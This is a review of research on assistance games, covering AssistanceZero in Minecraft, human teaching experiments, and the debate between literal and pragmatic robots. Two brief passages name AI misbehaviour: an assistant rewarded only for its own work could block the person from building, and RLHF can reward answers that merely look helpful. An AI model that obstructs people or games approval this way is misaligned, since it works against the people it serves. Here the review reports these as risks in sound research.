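*AssistanceZero* studies a game far too large for any of these methods. A person and an assistant build a house together in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells. Each cell can hold one of ten block types, including air. Only the person can see the plan of the house. Both receive a reward of 1 for each correct placement or removal of a block, and −1 for each incorrect one.

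There are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses and more than 20,000 possible actions, though few are available at any moment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' coordinator would have 20,000 raised to the power of 10⁴⁰⁰ rules to choose from. Even the modified Bellman update would have to store a value for every house. The researchers simplified the problem by fixing the human's policy and looking only for the assistant's best response to it. This removes the circular dependence between the two policies and turns the game into a POMDP, as Shah and colleagues had shown, but the method no longer looks for an optimal pair of policies.

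The researchers first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method that adjusts a policy by trial and error without modelling what will happen next. The results below come from 1,000 houses not used in training, where the assistants worked with a simulated human that imitated real players.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's block actions | Share of house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
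| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, first version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

PPO did badly because it had to learn both to predict the house and to act on its predictions from the same noisy reward. If the assistant thinks a cell should hold a certain block with probability p, and should otherwise be empty, placing the block earns 2p−1 on average. The assistant therefore does best to build nothing until its guesses are right more than half the time, and PPO learned to build almost nothing.

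The best version of PPO rewarded the assistant only for blocks it placed itself. The researchers warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant could gain by stopping the person from placing blocks so that it could place them instead.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, a system that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with tree search. The search simulates many possible sequences of moves and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. AlphaZero can do this because it knows the rules of the game. In the building game, the rewards and the person's next move depend on a house that the assistant can't see, so the network has to predict them. It has four outputs:

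- a probability for each action the assistant might take
- an estimate of the total reward still to come
- a probability for each type of block in each cell of the finished house
- a probability for each action the person might take next

In each simulated step, the search picks an action for the assistant, draws a likely action for the person from the fourth output, and computes the resulting state. It estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted houses. After the simulations, the assistant favours the action that the search tried most often. The third output serves as the robot's belief, but the network learns to produce it from practice games rather than by applying Bayes' rule.

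Two further tests show what the algorithm depends on. Without a memory of earlier moves, the assistant contributed nothing to the house, as we would expect if it has to infer the goal from what the person has done. With the search switched off after training, the assistant still built 27% of the house, the same as with it on. The search helped train the network, which could then act well without it.

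### Whether the simulated builder teaches

The assistant's success depends on how closely the fixed human policy resembles real people's behaviour. The researchers recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions. In half the sessions, participants worked alone, and in the other half, an experienced player helped without seeing the plan. The researchers then compared eight models of human behaviour.

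Two of the models were trained only to earn reward, one of which approximated a Boltzmann-rational person. Both predicted people's moves poorly and built much too fast. After ten minutes the Boltzmann-like model had finished 99% of a house, while real people had finished 80%. Networks that imitated the recordings predicted individual moves well but built too slowly, and the one trained on all 18 sessions had finished only 41% by then. The researchers chose piKL, which combines the two approaches by searching for rewarding moves but favouring those to which the imitation network gives a high probability. It had finished 75% of a house after ten minutes.

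This simulated builder's planning is oblivious, in the sense used earlier, and it does not choose moves to teach the assistant. When piKL looks ahead, it assumes the assistant will do nothing. Its plans account for blocks the assistant has already placed, but not for the assistant's beliefs or how the assistant would respond to a clearer move.

The imitation network might still have picked up some teaching habits, because half the recordings include a human helper who was trying to work out the plan. The prediction scores, where lower is better, give some indication of how much people changed their behaviour. On sessions with a helper, a network trained on such sessions scored 2.06 and one trained on solo building scored 2.15. On solo sessions, the same two networks scored 2.13 and 2.11. People seem to have built slightly differently with a helper, but the difference is small and each network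 learned from only nine sessions. The difference could also come from sharing the work rather than from teaching.

*AssistanceZero* reports that its assistant understands "pragmatic communication" and learns from corrections. In one example, the assistant builds the walls too high, the person removes one block, and the assistant removes the rest of the extra layer. This is useful, but a literal robot, which does not expect to be taught, could draw the same conclusion, because even someone who ignored the assistant would remove a block that did not belong in the house.

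The results therefore support one part of the case for assistance games by showing that an assistant can learn a complicated goal while it works, and help before it is certain, in a task of realistic size. They do not show whether the team gains when the human teaches, because the researchers did not train a second assistant with a simulated human who planned to inform it.

### Comparison with training from human feedback

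The researchers present assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. This can reward answers that only look helpful, and gives the model little reason to ask what the user meant. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the user's actual goal, so misleading the user earns no reward by itself.

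The researchers did not compare their assistant with one trained by RLHF, because people would have had to judge single moves. More than half of these are usually steps from one place to another, and it is hard to say whether stepping left is more helpful than stepping up. Instead, they reproduced the two stages that normally come before RLHF. For pretraining, a network learned to predict the moves in 10,000 simulated building sessions without seeing the plans. For supervised fine-tuning, it then learned to imitate the experienced player who had helped in the recorded sessions.

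The piKL builder needed 245 block actions when working alone, 241 with the fine-tuned assistant, and 179 with the AssistanceZero assistant. The fine-tuned assistant built about 3% of the house, while AssistanceZero built 26%. Part of this gap may come from the amount of practice. The fine-tuned assistant had nine sessions of expert help to imitate, although the researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings to get the most from them. AssistanceZero practised for about eight million simulated steps, with every move scored using the true plan.

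Sixteen people then tested the assistants. Each built the same house five times, once for practice and then once in each of four conditions, in varying order: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human helper. They rated the helpers' helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving the fine-tuned assistant 1.7 on average, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than alone. The participants knew that the assistant could not see the plan, so they had a reason to teach it, but the study did not measure whether they did.

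The researchers also outline, as future work, how the method could apply to chatbots. The messages would be the actions. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the task was done. For a programming assistant, the goal could be a set of tests, some hidden from the user, so that the assistant would gain by fixing bugs the user had not noticed. The two methods from 2026 could not simply be used at this scale, because their running times grow with the number of goals.

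## Experiments with people: do they teach, and does the robot benefit?

The house-building study did not measure whether people taught the assistant, but psychologists have measured teaching in smaller tasks. They ask one group to do a task and another to show a learner how to do it, then compare what the two groups do.

### Showing the way to a goal

In *Showing versus doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) recruited people through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk and had them move across a small grid to one of three goals. The "doing" group earned a bonus for each correct goal they reached. The "showing" group's bonus depended on how well a partner did after watching their moves. The partner did not know which goal was correct.

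One goal lay up and to the right of the start, and another in the lower right corner. People could reach the upper goal by going right and then up, or up and then right. Going right first looks like a trip to the lower corner until the person turns, so going up first helps an observer recognise the goal sooner. For two of the three goals, Ho and colleagues counted how often people reached the goal by the more revealing route. The showing group did so on 61% of trials and the doing group on 35%.

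An observer who watched to the end did not need this help, because the observer could see which goal the person reached. A robot that has to act before the person arrives would benefit more.

The researchers' model predicted no difference between the groups for the goal in the lower corner, but people in the showing group changed direction more than once in an average of 0.83 of their three trials, compared with 0.26 in the doing group. The researchers suggest that people may have been trying to show that they were moving directly towards the corner. A pragmatic robot relies on a model of how people teach, and here people seem to have used a signal that the model didn't include.

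### Showing which tiles are safe

The second experiment was closer to IRL, because the learner had to work out a reward function and use it somewhere else. Sixty people took part, and the researchers analysed data from 29 in each group. The participants crossed a grid to a yellow goal worth 10 points. White tiles were always safe, at 0 points. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or dangerous, at −2 points, which makes eight possible reward functions. Each point was worth two cents.

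The researchers told everyone which colours were safe. The doing group earned only their own points. The showing group also earned their own points, but the researchers told them that another person would watch them and then cross a different grid, and that this person's points would count towards their bonus.

The different grid is important because if a learner only has to repeat the task, the best way to teach the task is to do it and let the learner copy. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) make this point in *Communication in Action*, a further analysis of the same experiment. The staples game gave the same result when the human and the robot had the same options.

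Suppose two equally short routes lead to the goal, one across an orange tile and the other across white tiles only. Someone who is only doing the task is equally likely to take either route if orange is safe, but takes the white route if orange is dangerous. Seeing them take the white route therefore doubles a literal observer's odds that orange is dangerous. Someone who knows that orange is safe can avoid misleading the observer by walking over the orange tile.

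Walking over the orange tile several times doesn't help the person reach the goal, but it teaches the observer even more than walking over it once if the observer thinks people are careless. Suppose the observer expects people to choose a dangerous orange tile over a free white one a quarter of the time, and a safe orange tile half the time. Each choice of orange doubles the odds that it is safe. Starting from even odds, the observer's belief that orange is safe rises to 67% after one step onto it, 80% after two and 89% after three, if stepping off again reveals nothing.

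Showing that a colour is dangerous is harder, because a person who steps on it loses points and makes it look safe. A person can at best avoid it conspicuously, for example by visiting only the other two colours.

People in the showing group did take paths like these. The table gives the averages. Entropy measures how evenly someone spread their visits over the three colours, and it is 0 if they visited only one.

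| | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of colours visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits to coloured tiles, after reaching the first one | 82% | 87% |
| Returns to a tile already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

All three differences were statistically significant. Ho and colleagues report a test statistic of 2.82 for returns to earlier tiles, but their averages and standard errors imply about 5.8. Either value would be significant. The first two differences are modest. Returning to earlier tiles is the clearest sign of teaching, since people in the doing group hardly ever did it.

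Random wandering could also have produced the showing group's more varied paths and more frequent returns. To check this, the researchers fitted two models to people's paths: an ordinary planner that could be as random as needed to fit the data, and a teaching model that chose paths by how well they would inform a literal observer. The teaching model fitted the showing group better, and the ordinary planner fitted the doing group better.

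In *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (2018), Ho, Littman and colleagues improved the teaching model so that it weighs points against information. If b is the observer's belief in the true reward function before a step and b′ is the belief after it, the teacher's reward for that step is:

points + κ · (b′ − b)

The number κ sets how much the teacher values informing the observer. A CIRL game has no such number, because the human values information only for the reward it later brings. In the experiment, the learner's points gave people a similar reason to inform the learner.

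As in the block-building game, teaching did not lower the showing group's scores. They made extra moves, but the game deducted no points for steps or safe tiles, so they earned about as much on their own grids as the doing group did (p = 0.80).

### What an algorithm learned from the demonstrations

Ho and colleagues then gave both groups' paths to a standard IRL algorithm, which looks for the reward function that would make the observed path most probable if the person were only doing the task. The algorithm's estimate was closer to the true reward function when it learned from the showing group. This experiment paired a teaching human with a literal robot, and its result agrees with the navigation experiment by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, where the teacher was a program.

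The researchers show the size of this improvement only in a graph. *Communication in Action* gives figures for a different learner, a simulated observer that used Bayes' rule to infer both the reward function and whether the person was teaching. Showing raised its final belief in the true reward function by 0.23, on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised its belief that the person was teaching by only 0.09. People's actions therefore contained some evidence that they meant to teach, but not enough to identify every teacher.

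### Learners who know that someone is teaching them

A pragmatic robot should learn more from a teaching human than a literal robot does. Ho and colleagues tested the same idea with human learners. They took all 464 paths from the coloured-tile experiment, half from each group, and showed them to new participants. Each participant watched one path, judged whether each of the three colours was safe, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They won or lost five cents on each answer.

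The researchers told half of these observers that their partner knew they were watching and was trying to show them which colours were safe. They told the other half nothing about this. They assigned these instructions regardless of which group the path came from, so some observers were wrongly told that they were watching a teacher.

Observers who saw a path from the showing group had about 1.5 times the odds of judging a colour correctly. Those who heard that their partner was teaching had 1.14 times the odds. For an observer who would otherwise be right 80% of the time, seeing a path from the showing group would raise accuracy to about 86%, and hearing that the partner was teaching would raise it to about 82%. As in the simulated cooking task, the teacher's behaviour mattered more than the learner's interpretation of it.

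Confidence followed a different pattern. It rose by 3.3 points when people watched a path from the showing group and by 3.6 when they were told they were watching a teacher, so believing the path came from a teacher raised confidence about as much as watching a real teacher did.

If pragmatic interpretation works by decoding deliberate signals, telling observers that their partner was teaching should have helped more when it was true. The researchers found no significant difference (p = 0.52), but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. Some observers who were told nothing may have assumed that their partner was teaching, which would have made the instruction look less useful. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, later used the coloured-tile demonstrations to compare literal and pragmatic robots.

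Interpretation can matter more when an action is puzzling. *Communication in Action* discusses an experiment by Király and colleagues (2013) in which infants watched an adult switch on a light by touching it with the head. Some adults had their hands free, while others were using them to hold a blanket. When the adult first looked at the infant and called the infant's name, infants copied the head movement more often if the adult's hands had been free. When the adult did not engage with the infant, the researchers detected no such difference. A learner who expects to be taught can reason that an adult with free hands must have had a purpose in using their head, whereas an adult holding a blanket had no choice.

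### Teaching when it costs points

In a further experiment by Ho and colleagues, teaching meant giving up points. Eighty people crossed grids to a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point for each step and 10 for each red tile. Green "jumper" tiles could carry a player over the next tile. Strong jumpers did this three quarters of the time and weak ones a quarter of the time. The researchers told everyone which kind they had. The 41 people in the showing group also heard that a partner would watch and then judge whether the jumpers were strong or weak. These players would win 50 points if the partner was right and lose 50 if not.

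The simplest way to teach is to jump often and let the partner see the results. One successful jump triples the odds that the jumpers are strong, because strong jumpers succeed three times as often. A person can also teach by jumping towards a red tile. Someone with weak jumpers would usually avoid this because they would probably land on the tile, so the attempt itself is evidence that the jumpers are strong.

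The decision to try a jump can still be evidence of a strong jumper even if the jump fails. Suppose people with strong jumpers are six times as likely to try a risky jump as people with weak ones. An observer who starts at even odds should multiply the odds on strong by six for the attempt and divide them by three for the failure, which makes strong twice as likely as weak. An observer who looked only at the outcome would think weak was three times as likely as strong.

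The showing group made 0.71 more jumps per round than the doing group, and the odds that a jump was risky were about 2.7 times as high. The risky jumps suggest that people expected their partner to reason about their intentions. In simulations, a teacher who expected the partner to look only at outcomes made more jumps but not more risky ones.

People were therefore willing to give up points to teach, but they had good reason to. A right answer was worth 100 points more than a wrong one, so raising the partner's chance of being right by one percentage point was enough to offset an extra step. Jumping over a red tile with strong jumpers lost 2.5 points on average in penalties, which a gain of 2.5 percentage points would offset. The experiment does not show whether people would still have taught if teaching had gained them only slightly more than they gave up, as in the staples game.

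The researchers then showed these games to 320 new observers. Games from the showing group more than doubled the odds of a correct answer. Telling observers that their partner was teaching them made no measurable difference this time. Ho and colleagues suggest that interpretation could help less here because observers had to distinguish only two possibilities instead of eight.

### Twelve people and two virtual robots

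In these experiments the learner watched and then acted alone. In a pilot study of their cooking task, Malik and colleagues instead gave people a robot that helped while it was still learning.

Twelve people each cooked with two virtual robots, one trained with CIRL and the other with IRL. There were three ingredients, and the person and the robot each had two turns. The robot moved first, and the person saw its choice before making their own. The robot did not know which recipe the researchers had assigned, and the person could not finish a meal without its help. Each participant cooked four times with each robot, once each with two, three, four and five possible recipes, not necessarily in that order. The researchers varied which robot came first.

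Across all the meals, the CIRL robot did better, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.08). The advantage depended on the number of recipes (p = 0.002). The two robots did about equally well with two, three or four recipes, and the CIRL robot did significantly better with five. Malik and colleagues had predicted that it would have an advantage on harder problems, so this result is more credible than a pattern noticed afterwards. But each participant cooked only once with each robot at each level, so the comparison at five recipes includes only twelve meals per robot, and a single meal changes a robot's success rate by eight percentage points.

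The two robots differed more clearly in participants' opinions than in success rates. Ten of the twelve participants preferred the CIRL robot, and nine found it easier to work with. One man found the IRL robot easier but preferred the CIRL robot because he felt more "understood" by it. On seven-point scales, participants rated the CIRL robot significantly higher for fluency, contribution, trust, capability and predictability. Several described the IRL robot as "not intelligent".

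However, the researchers had told participants that the CIRL robot was a "student" that expected them to teach it, and that the IRL robot was an "observer" that would learn by watching them do the task as well as they could. The descriptions were there so that people could adapt to each robot, but they may also have influenced the ratings. People may forgive a student's mistakes more readily, or guess which robot the researchers hope will do better.

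Ten of the twelve participants had technical backgrounds, ten were men, and all were between 18 and 25. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that such people may have understood the two descriptions better than others would. They call the study "very preliminary" in their main text, but in their appendix they claim strong evidence that CIRL is more effective than IRL in practice. That is too much to conclude from twelve people and an overall difference that was not significant.

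### Teaching a robot that does not expect it

Many participants said they behaved much the same way with both robots. One said she was "picking her ingredients to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible" with either robot. She was therefore teaching even the robot that expected her to act as if it were not learning.

This is a problem for IRL's assumption that the person is oblivious to the robot's learning. The designer can choose how an IRL robot interprets an action, but cannot make the person oblivious. With either robot, the person got the meal only if the robot worked out the recipe. Like the human in the staples game, the person therefore had a reason to teach even the IRL robot.

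If people did teach both robots, the pilot compared two ways of interpreting a teaching human, with no oblivious human as a baseline, so we can't learn from it how much a team gains when the person starts to teach. People teaching both robots could also explain why the robots did about equally well with up to four recipes, since in the simulations a teaching cook did just as well with the better of the two literal robots.

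The evidence that people taught both robots comes from participants' own descriptions afterwards. They might have wanted to appear consistent, or might have remembered a strategy that they used only some of the time. A count of their choices would be stronger evidence, but Malik and colleagues do not report how often participants chose an ingredient that an oblivious cook would have had no reason to prefer, or how often they waited as a signal.

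### Teaching without being asked

Together, these experiments give good evidence that people can teach in small tasks. Without being trained to teach, people choose revealing routes, repeat useful actions and take sensible risks. The experiments do not show how often people would do this in ordinary use, when nobody has told them the robot is learning.

In the coloured-tile experiment, the doing group heard nothing about an observer. The showing group knew that someone would watch them, had instructions to show that person the safe colours, and expected to earn money if the person learned. Any of these could have caused the difference between the groups. Separating their effects would have required a third group who knew that a learner was watching but had no instructions to teach it. Someone with a new household robot would often be in that position.

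The participants also knew unusually well what the learner needed. Before the main task, each had spent eight rounds learning by trial and error which colours were safe, and had then applied this to new grids. They had therefore been in the learner's position, and they knew there were only eight possible answers. A person at home may not know which goals a robot is choosing between. They might carefully demonstrate something the robot has already learned and leave out what it has got wrong.

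Longer tasks could make teaching even harder. Ho and colleagues note that their results might differ in longer, more complex tasks, and Malik and colleagues warn that people may be less willing or able to teach over many steps. In a two-turn game, a person can work out how the robot will interpret each ingredient, but someone building a whole house would have to reason this way hundreds of times while also thinking about the house.

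Ho and Griffiths (2021) write in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* that engineers often ask them for a standard model of human behaviour but that none exists, so a designer cannot use one to avoid the question. They also point out that people change their behaviour in response to the system they are using. Data from people working alone, or with an earlier robot, may therefore be a poor guide to how people will behave with a new one.

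In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) gave novices guidance based on machine teaching, a set of methods for calculating which examples would most help a learning algorithm. The novices practised teaching a robot a motor skill with only eight demonstrations. The guidance improved the robot's learning by 89% on that skill and by 70% on skills the novices had not practised teaching. Such large gains suggest that, unlike the optimal human in a CIRL game, people who want to teach a robot may still choose demonstrations that are far from the most useful ones.

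The robot can also tell people what it is missing. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a study in which a real robot arm asks for demonstrations in different ways. In one condition it gives no context, and in another it first carries out the task as it currently understands it, so that the person can see what goes wrong. The study compares both with requests that explain which features of the task the robot has misunderstood. The demonstrations are scored by how much reward the robot earns after running maximum entropy IRL on them, which is useful because a demonstration can look careful and still teach the robot little.

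Experiments should also measure the teacher's effort, because repeating a demonstration with a physical robot can be tiring, whereas extra moves on a small grid take a few seconds. In *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025), 26 people used a joystick to teach a simulated robot to push an object past an obstacle. The study recorded how long they spent giving demonstrations under the robot's guidance and how many of their attempts failed.

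In all three studies, researchers asked people for demonstrations, so the studies test how well people teach on request. A study of unprompted teaching would give people a task they wanted done and a robot that was still learning, without asking them to teach it. Researchers could then measure how often people took extra trouble to make their goal clear, and whether they kept doing so after the first few days.

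## When the robot misjudges whether it is being taught

Until someone runs such a study, designers must decide how a robot should interpret people without knowing how many will teach it. Some robots will therefore misjudge whether they are being taught. Milli and Dragan asked whether it does more harm to treat an oblivious person as a teacher or to treat a teacher as an oblivious person.

### Grass and pavement

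In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and has to learn whether it may also walk on the grass by watching a person walk somewhere. If the grass is fine too, an oblivious person is equally likely to take either, while a teaching person always takes the grass to show that it is fine. If the grass is off limits, both people stay on the pavement.

Suppose the robot starts at even odds that the grass is off limits, then sees the person on the pavement. A literal robot raises that probability to two thirds, and a pragmatic robot raises it to one. The pragmatic robot infers too much if the person is oblivious, because she might have taken the pavement anyway, and the literal robot infers too little if she is teaching, because she would have used the grass if it were allowed.

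The harm from either error depends on what the robot does next. Suppose it has its own errand, and crossing the grass earns 3 if the grass is fine and −1 if it is off limits, while taking the pavement earns 0. Both robots cross if they saw her on the grass. If they saw her on the pavement, the pragmatic robot stays on the pavement, but the literal robot still crosses, because it sees a 1/3 chance of earning 3 and a 2/3 chance of losing 1, which averages 1/3. The table shows what each robot earns on average.

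| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Oblivious person** | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| **Teaching person** | 1.00 | 1.50 |

When the person is oblivious, the pragmatic robot sometimes avoids grass it could have used. The literal robot crosses the grass even after a person who is teaching has shown it that the grass is off limits.

### A ranking in three steps

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairings come in the same order in every game where the human and the robot share a payoff. Write H₀ for the oblivious human, H₁ for the teaching human, R₀ for the literal robot and R₁ for the pragmatic robot. U(H, R) is the average payoff when H works with R. The proof has one step for each inequality:

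1. U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because the pragmatic robot is the best response to the teaching human.
2. U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because the teaching human does at least as well with the literal robot as the oblivious human does.
3. U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because the literal robot is the best response to the oblivious human.

The payoff can be the reward the pair earns or the accuracy of the robot's inference. In the grass example, the four payoffs are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.75. A teaching human with a literal robot never does worse than an oblivious human with a pragmatic robot, so Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal robot is more robust to having the wrong model.

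The first and third steps assume that the robot responds perfectly to its model of the human, that its prior over goals is right, and that the human behaves exactly as one of the two models predicts. The second step assumes less about her behavior. She may teach badly, as long as the literal robot does no worse than it would if she ignored the robot. Even this weaker assumption can fail, for example when a cook waits to signal that the goal is a sandwich and the literal robot expects her to make no mistakes.

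### How many people have to teach

The ranking compares two mismatched pairs that differ in both the human and the robot. A designer chooses only the robot, so they need to compare the two robots with the same people. The proof shows that the pragmatic robot is at least as good with teachers and the literal robot is at least as good with oblivious people. It does not show how large either advantage is, and the better robot for a mixed population depends on those sizes.

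Let the *gain* be what the pragmatic robot adds with a teaching human, U(H₁, R₁) − U(H₁, R₀), and the *loss* what it costs with an oblivious one, U(H₀, R₀) − U(H₀, R₁). If a share t of people teach, choosing the pragmatic robot changes the average payoff by

t · gain − (1 − t) · loss

This is zero when t = loss / (gain + loss). The pragmatic robot is better than the literal robot when t is above this break-even share, and worse when t is below it.

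In the grass example the gain is 0.5 and the loss is 0.25, so the pragmatic robot is better if more than a third of people teach. This threshold depends heavily on the stakes. If crossing permitted grass earned 8 instead of 3, taking a chance on the grass, as the literal robot does, would be worth more, and the threshold would rise to three quarters. If it earned less than 2, the literal robot would also stay on the pavement after seeing her there, and the choice of robot would make no difference.

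The cooking table from Malik and colleagues allows the same calculation. When cooks make mistakes and robots expect mistakes, the pragmatic robot succeeds 96.9% of the time with a teaching cook and the literal robot 75.2%, a gain of 21.7 percentage points. With an oblivious cook, the pragmatic robot succeeds 40.9% of the time and the literal robot 48.4%, a loss of 7.5 points. The pragmatic robot therefore does better on average if more than about 26% of cooks are teaching (7.5/29.2).

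The 26% figure is calculated from one small simulation and depends on which literal robot we use, so a designer could not use it to choose a robot for a real kitchen. The literal robot that expects no mistakes scores 0.972 with the same teaching cook and 0.378 with the same oblivious cook. Compared with this robot, the pragmatic one does very slightly worse with the teacher and slightly better with the oblivious cook, the reverse of the usual pattern. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

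### The test on real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan also compared the two robots on paths that real people had taken in Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile experiment. Each robot watched a path and guessed which of the eight possible reward functions was the true one. The robots' models of people used the settings that Ho and colleagues had found to fit these demonstrations best, so the pragmatic robot started with a good description of how this group taught.

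As the ranking predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with the doing group than the literal robot did with the showing group. Surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic robot with the showing group, whose members were trying to teach. That difference was not significant, so the two robots may be equally good with teachers. If the pragmatic robot has no advantage even with teachers, its break-even share is 100%, and a designer has no reason to choose it for this task.

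When Milli and Dragan replaced the real paths with paths generated by the teaching model, the pragmatic robot did better than the literal one, as the theory predicts. The trouble with the real paths must therefore come from some difference between real teachers and the model.

Perhaps some people in the showing group did not teach. Milli and Dragan checked which model described each person better. The oblivious model was the better fit for 89.7% of the doing group, but the teaching model was better for only 70.0% of the showing group. They then simulated teachers who followed the teaching model 70% of the time. The pragmatic robot's accuracy dropped by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed.

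Each person may instead teach only some of the time. In a second simulation, the person chose each step from the teaching model with probability α and from the oblivious model otherwise. An α of 0.5 fitted the showing group best, but even 0.01 or 0.99 fitted far better than either model alone. This may have more to do with how fit is calculated than with how people teach. If a model gives one step a probability of one in a million, that step alone makes the model fit the whole path badly. Mixing in 1% of a model that gives the same step a probability of one half raises the step's probability to about one in 200.

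When every simulated person had an α of 0.5, the pragmatic robot was right 97% of the time. When each had the α that best fitted a real member of the showing group, its accuracy fell to 90%, because α varied a great deal from person to person. The literal robot's accuracy again did not change.

Neither simulation explains the whole result, since a pragmatic robot with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal one. Real teachers must also differ from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan did not identify. The two researchers think the best reason to choose the literal robot is that it tolerates such unknown differences.

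An obvious fix is to have the pragmatic robot assume that people teach only part of the time. If the robot knew the right mixture, its best response would do at least as well on average as either of the other two robots. Milli and Dragan tried this with their mixed model, and the robot did no better on the real demonstrations. They describe estimating how much each person teaches, but the accuracy they plot was computed with one α for everybody. A robot that estimated α separately for each person might still have done better.

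The test also has limits as evidence about household robots. The showing group believed they were teaching another person, and they got no feedback on what the learner had understood. A robot's guess counted as correct only if it matched the exact reward function, so getting two of the three colours right counted as a failure. A robot that only had to cross the next grid safely might have done almost as well with such a guess.

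### Predicting well and inferring badly

Milli and Dragan use a small example to prove that a model can describe people better and still leave the robot worse informed. We can set their example in the kitchen. Suppose the woman has a third possible first job, opening the tea tin. A researcher records nine mornings, knowing what she wanted each time, and compares two models of her behaviour.

| | Mornings | Model A's probability | Model B's probability |
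|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted coffee, ground beans | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Wanted coffee, filled kettle | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Wanted tea, filled kettle | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Wanted tea, opened tin | 4 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

We can measure how well a model predicts by multiplying the probabilities it gives to the nine things she did. Model A's product is four times model B's, mainly because model B underrates the tea tin.

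A robot can use either model to infer the drink, starting from even odds. With both models, it identifies coffee from the beans and tea from the tin, so only the kettle separates them. After a full kettle, the odds stay even under model A, while the probability of tea rises to two thirds under model B. She filled the kettle on three mornings, wanting tea on two of them. Model A gives the true drinks a combined probability of ½ × ½ × ½, or 1/8. Model B gives them a higher probability of ⅔ × ⅔ × ⅓, or 4/27. Milli and Dragan's paper has an extra factor of ⅔ in this last product, which would make the result lower than 1/8 and contradict their claim, but their nine observations give 4/27.

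Model A's probabilities match the recorded frequencies exactly, but it infers worse than model B because the robot starts at even odds, when she wanted tea on six mornings out of nine. Model B overestimates how often tea drinkers fill the kettle, which happens to compensate for the bad prior. If the robot started with a two-thirds probability of tea, model A would be better at both jobs.

This result can also occur without a bad prior. One model might predict very well which hand she uses, which has nothing to do with the drink, while another might be better at relating her jobs to what she wants. The first could then predict her actions better overall but be worse at inferring what she wants. Similarly, many steps on the coloured grids reveal little about which tiles are safe, so a model could fit most of a path and still misjudge the few informative steps.

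### The argument from control

Lazarski and Fisac replied to this criticism in 2026, arguing that a pragmatic robot responds more to what the person does, however accurate its model of her, and that this gives her more control over the outcome. They also argue that it avoids the overconfidence of literal robots. They support this with proofs and calculated beliefs for simulated players who behave as the robot expects. They did not test the claim with real people or with a simulated person who fails to teach.

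We can work out the missing case from the rewards in their block-building task. Suppose, as before, that 20% of people want the less likely shape and the rest want the L. The literal robot finishes the L whatever the person does. The pragmatic robot finishes the L if the person places a block on top, and the less likely shape if the person places it at the side.

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
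|---|---|---|
| Oblivious, wants the L | 2 | 1 |
| Oblivious, wants the other shape | 0 | 2 |
| Teaching, wants the L | 2 | 2 |
| Teaching, wants the other shape | 0 | 2 |

The reply is right about people who want the other shape. The pragmatic robot gives them that shape even if they have never thought about what the robot believes, because a side block is their only sensible move. But oblivious people who want the L can lose out. Half of them start at the side, and the pragmatic robot takes this as a request for the other shape. The pragmatic robot is then the overconfident one, since two thirds of the oblivious people who start at the side want the L.

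On average, oblivious people earn 1.6 with the literal robot and 1.2 with the pragmatic one, while people who teach earn 1.6 and 2. The two robots therefore do equally well when 50% of people teach. More generally, if a proportion b of people want the other shape and b is below one third, this break-even share is (1 − 3b)/(1 − b). It is 14% when b is 30%, and 89% when b is 5%. The rarer a goal is, the surer a designer must be that people are teaching before making the robot treat one ordinary action as a sign of that goal.

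These figures assume the robot's prior is right. Suppose half of all people want the other shape but the robot's prior is still 20%. Oblivious people then average 1 with the literal robot and 1.5 with the pragmatic one, so the pragmatic robot is better even if nobody teaches. The third step of Milli and Dragan's proof no longer applies, because a literal robot with a wrong prior does not give its best response. Lazarski and Fisac's argument is therefore strongest when the designer has little idea what people will want.

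Control also matters more if people can learn from the robot's mistakes. Someone who wanted the L and got the wrong shape from the pragmatic robot can put her block on top next time, but if she wanted the other shape and the literal robot built the L, she has no better move to try.

### People who can see what the robot has understood

In *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication*, Pu, Ellis and colleagues (2020) let people interact with both kinds of learner and see each learner's guesses as they went. The learners were program synthesisers, which write a program from a user's examples of its intended output. Each program drew one of 17,976 patterns of chickens, pigs and pebbles on a seven-by-seven grid.

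The literal synthesiser treated every program that fitted the examples as equally likely. The pragmatic one also took into account why the user would have chosen those examples. Pu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a row of four squares. The user has an unbroken segment in mind and marks the two middle squares as filled. Four segments fit, and a literal synthesiser gives each a probability of 25%. A pragmatic synthesiser gives 31% to the segment containing only those two squares, because a user with a longer segment in mind might well have marked its ends.

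Forty-eight people passed a quiz on the instructions, then worked with both synthesisers in random order, trying to get each to draw ten patterns. They placed one symbol at a time, and after each symbol the synthesiser showed its best guess at the whole pattern. Pu and colleagues report that people communicated more efficiently with the pragmatic version.

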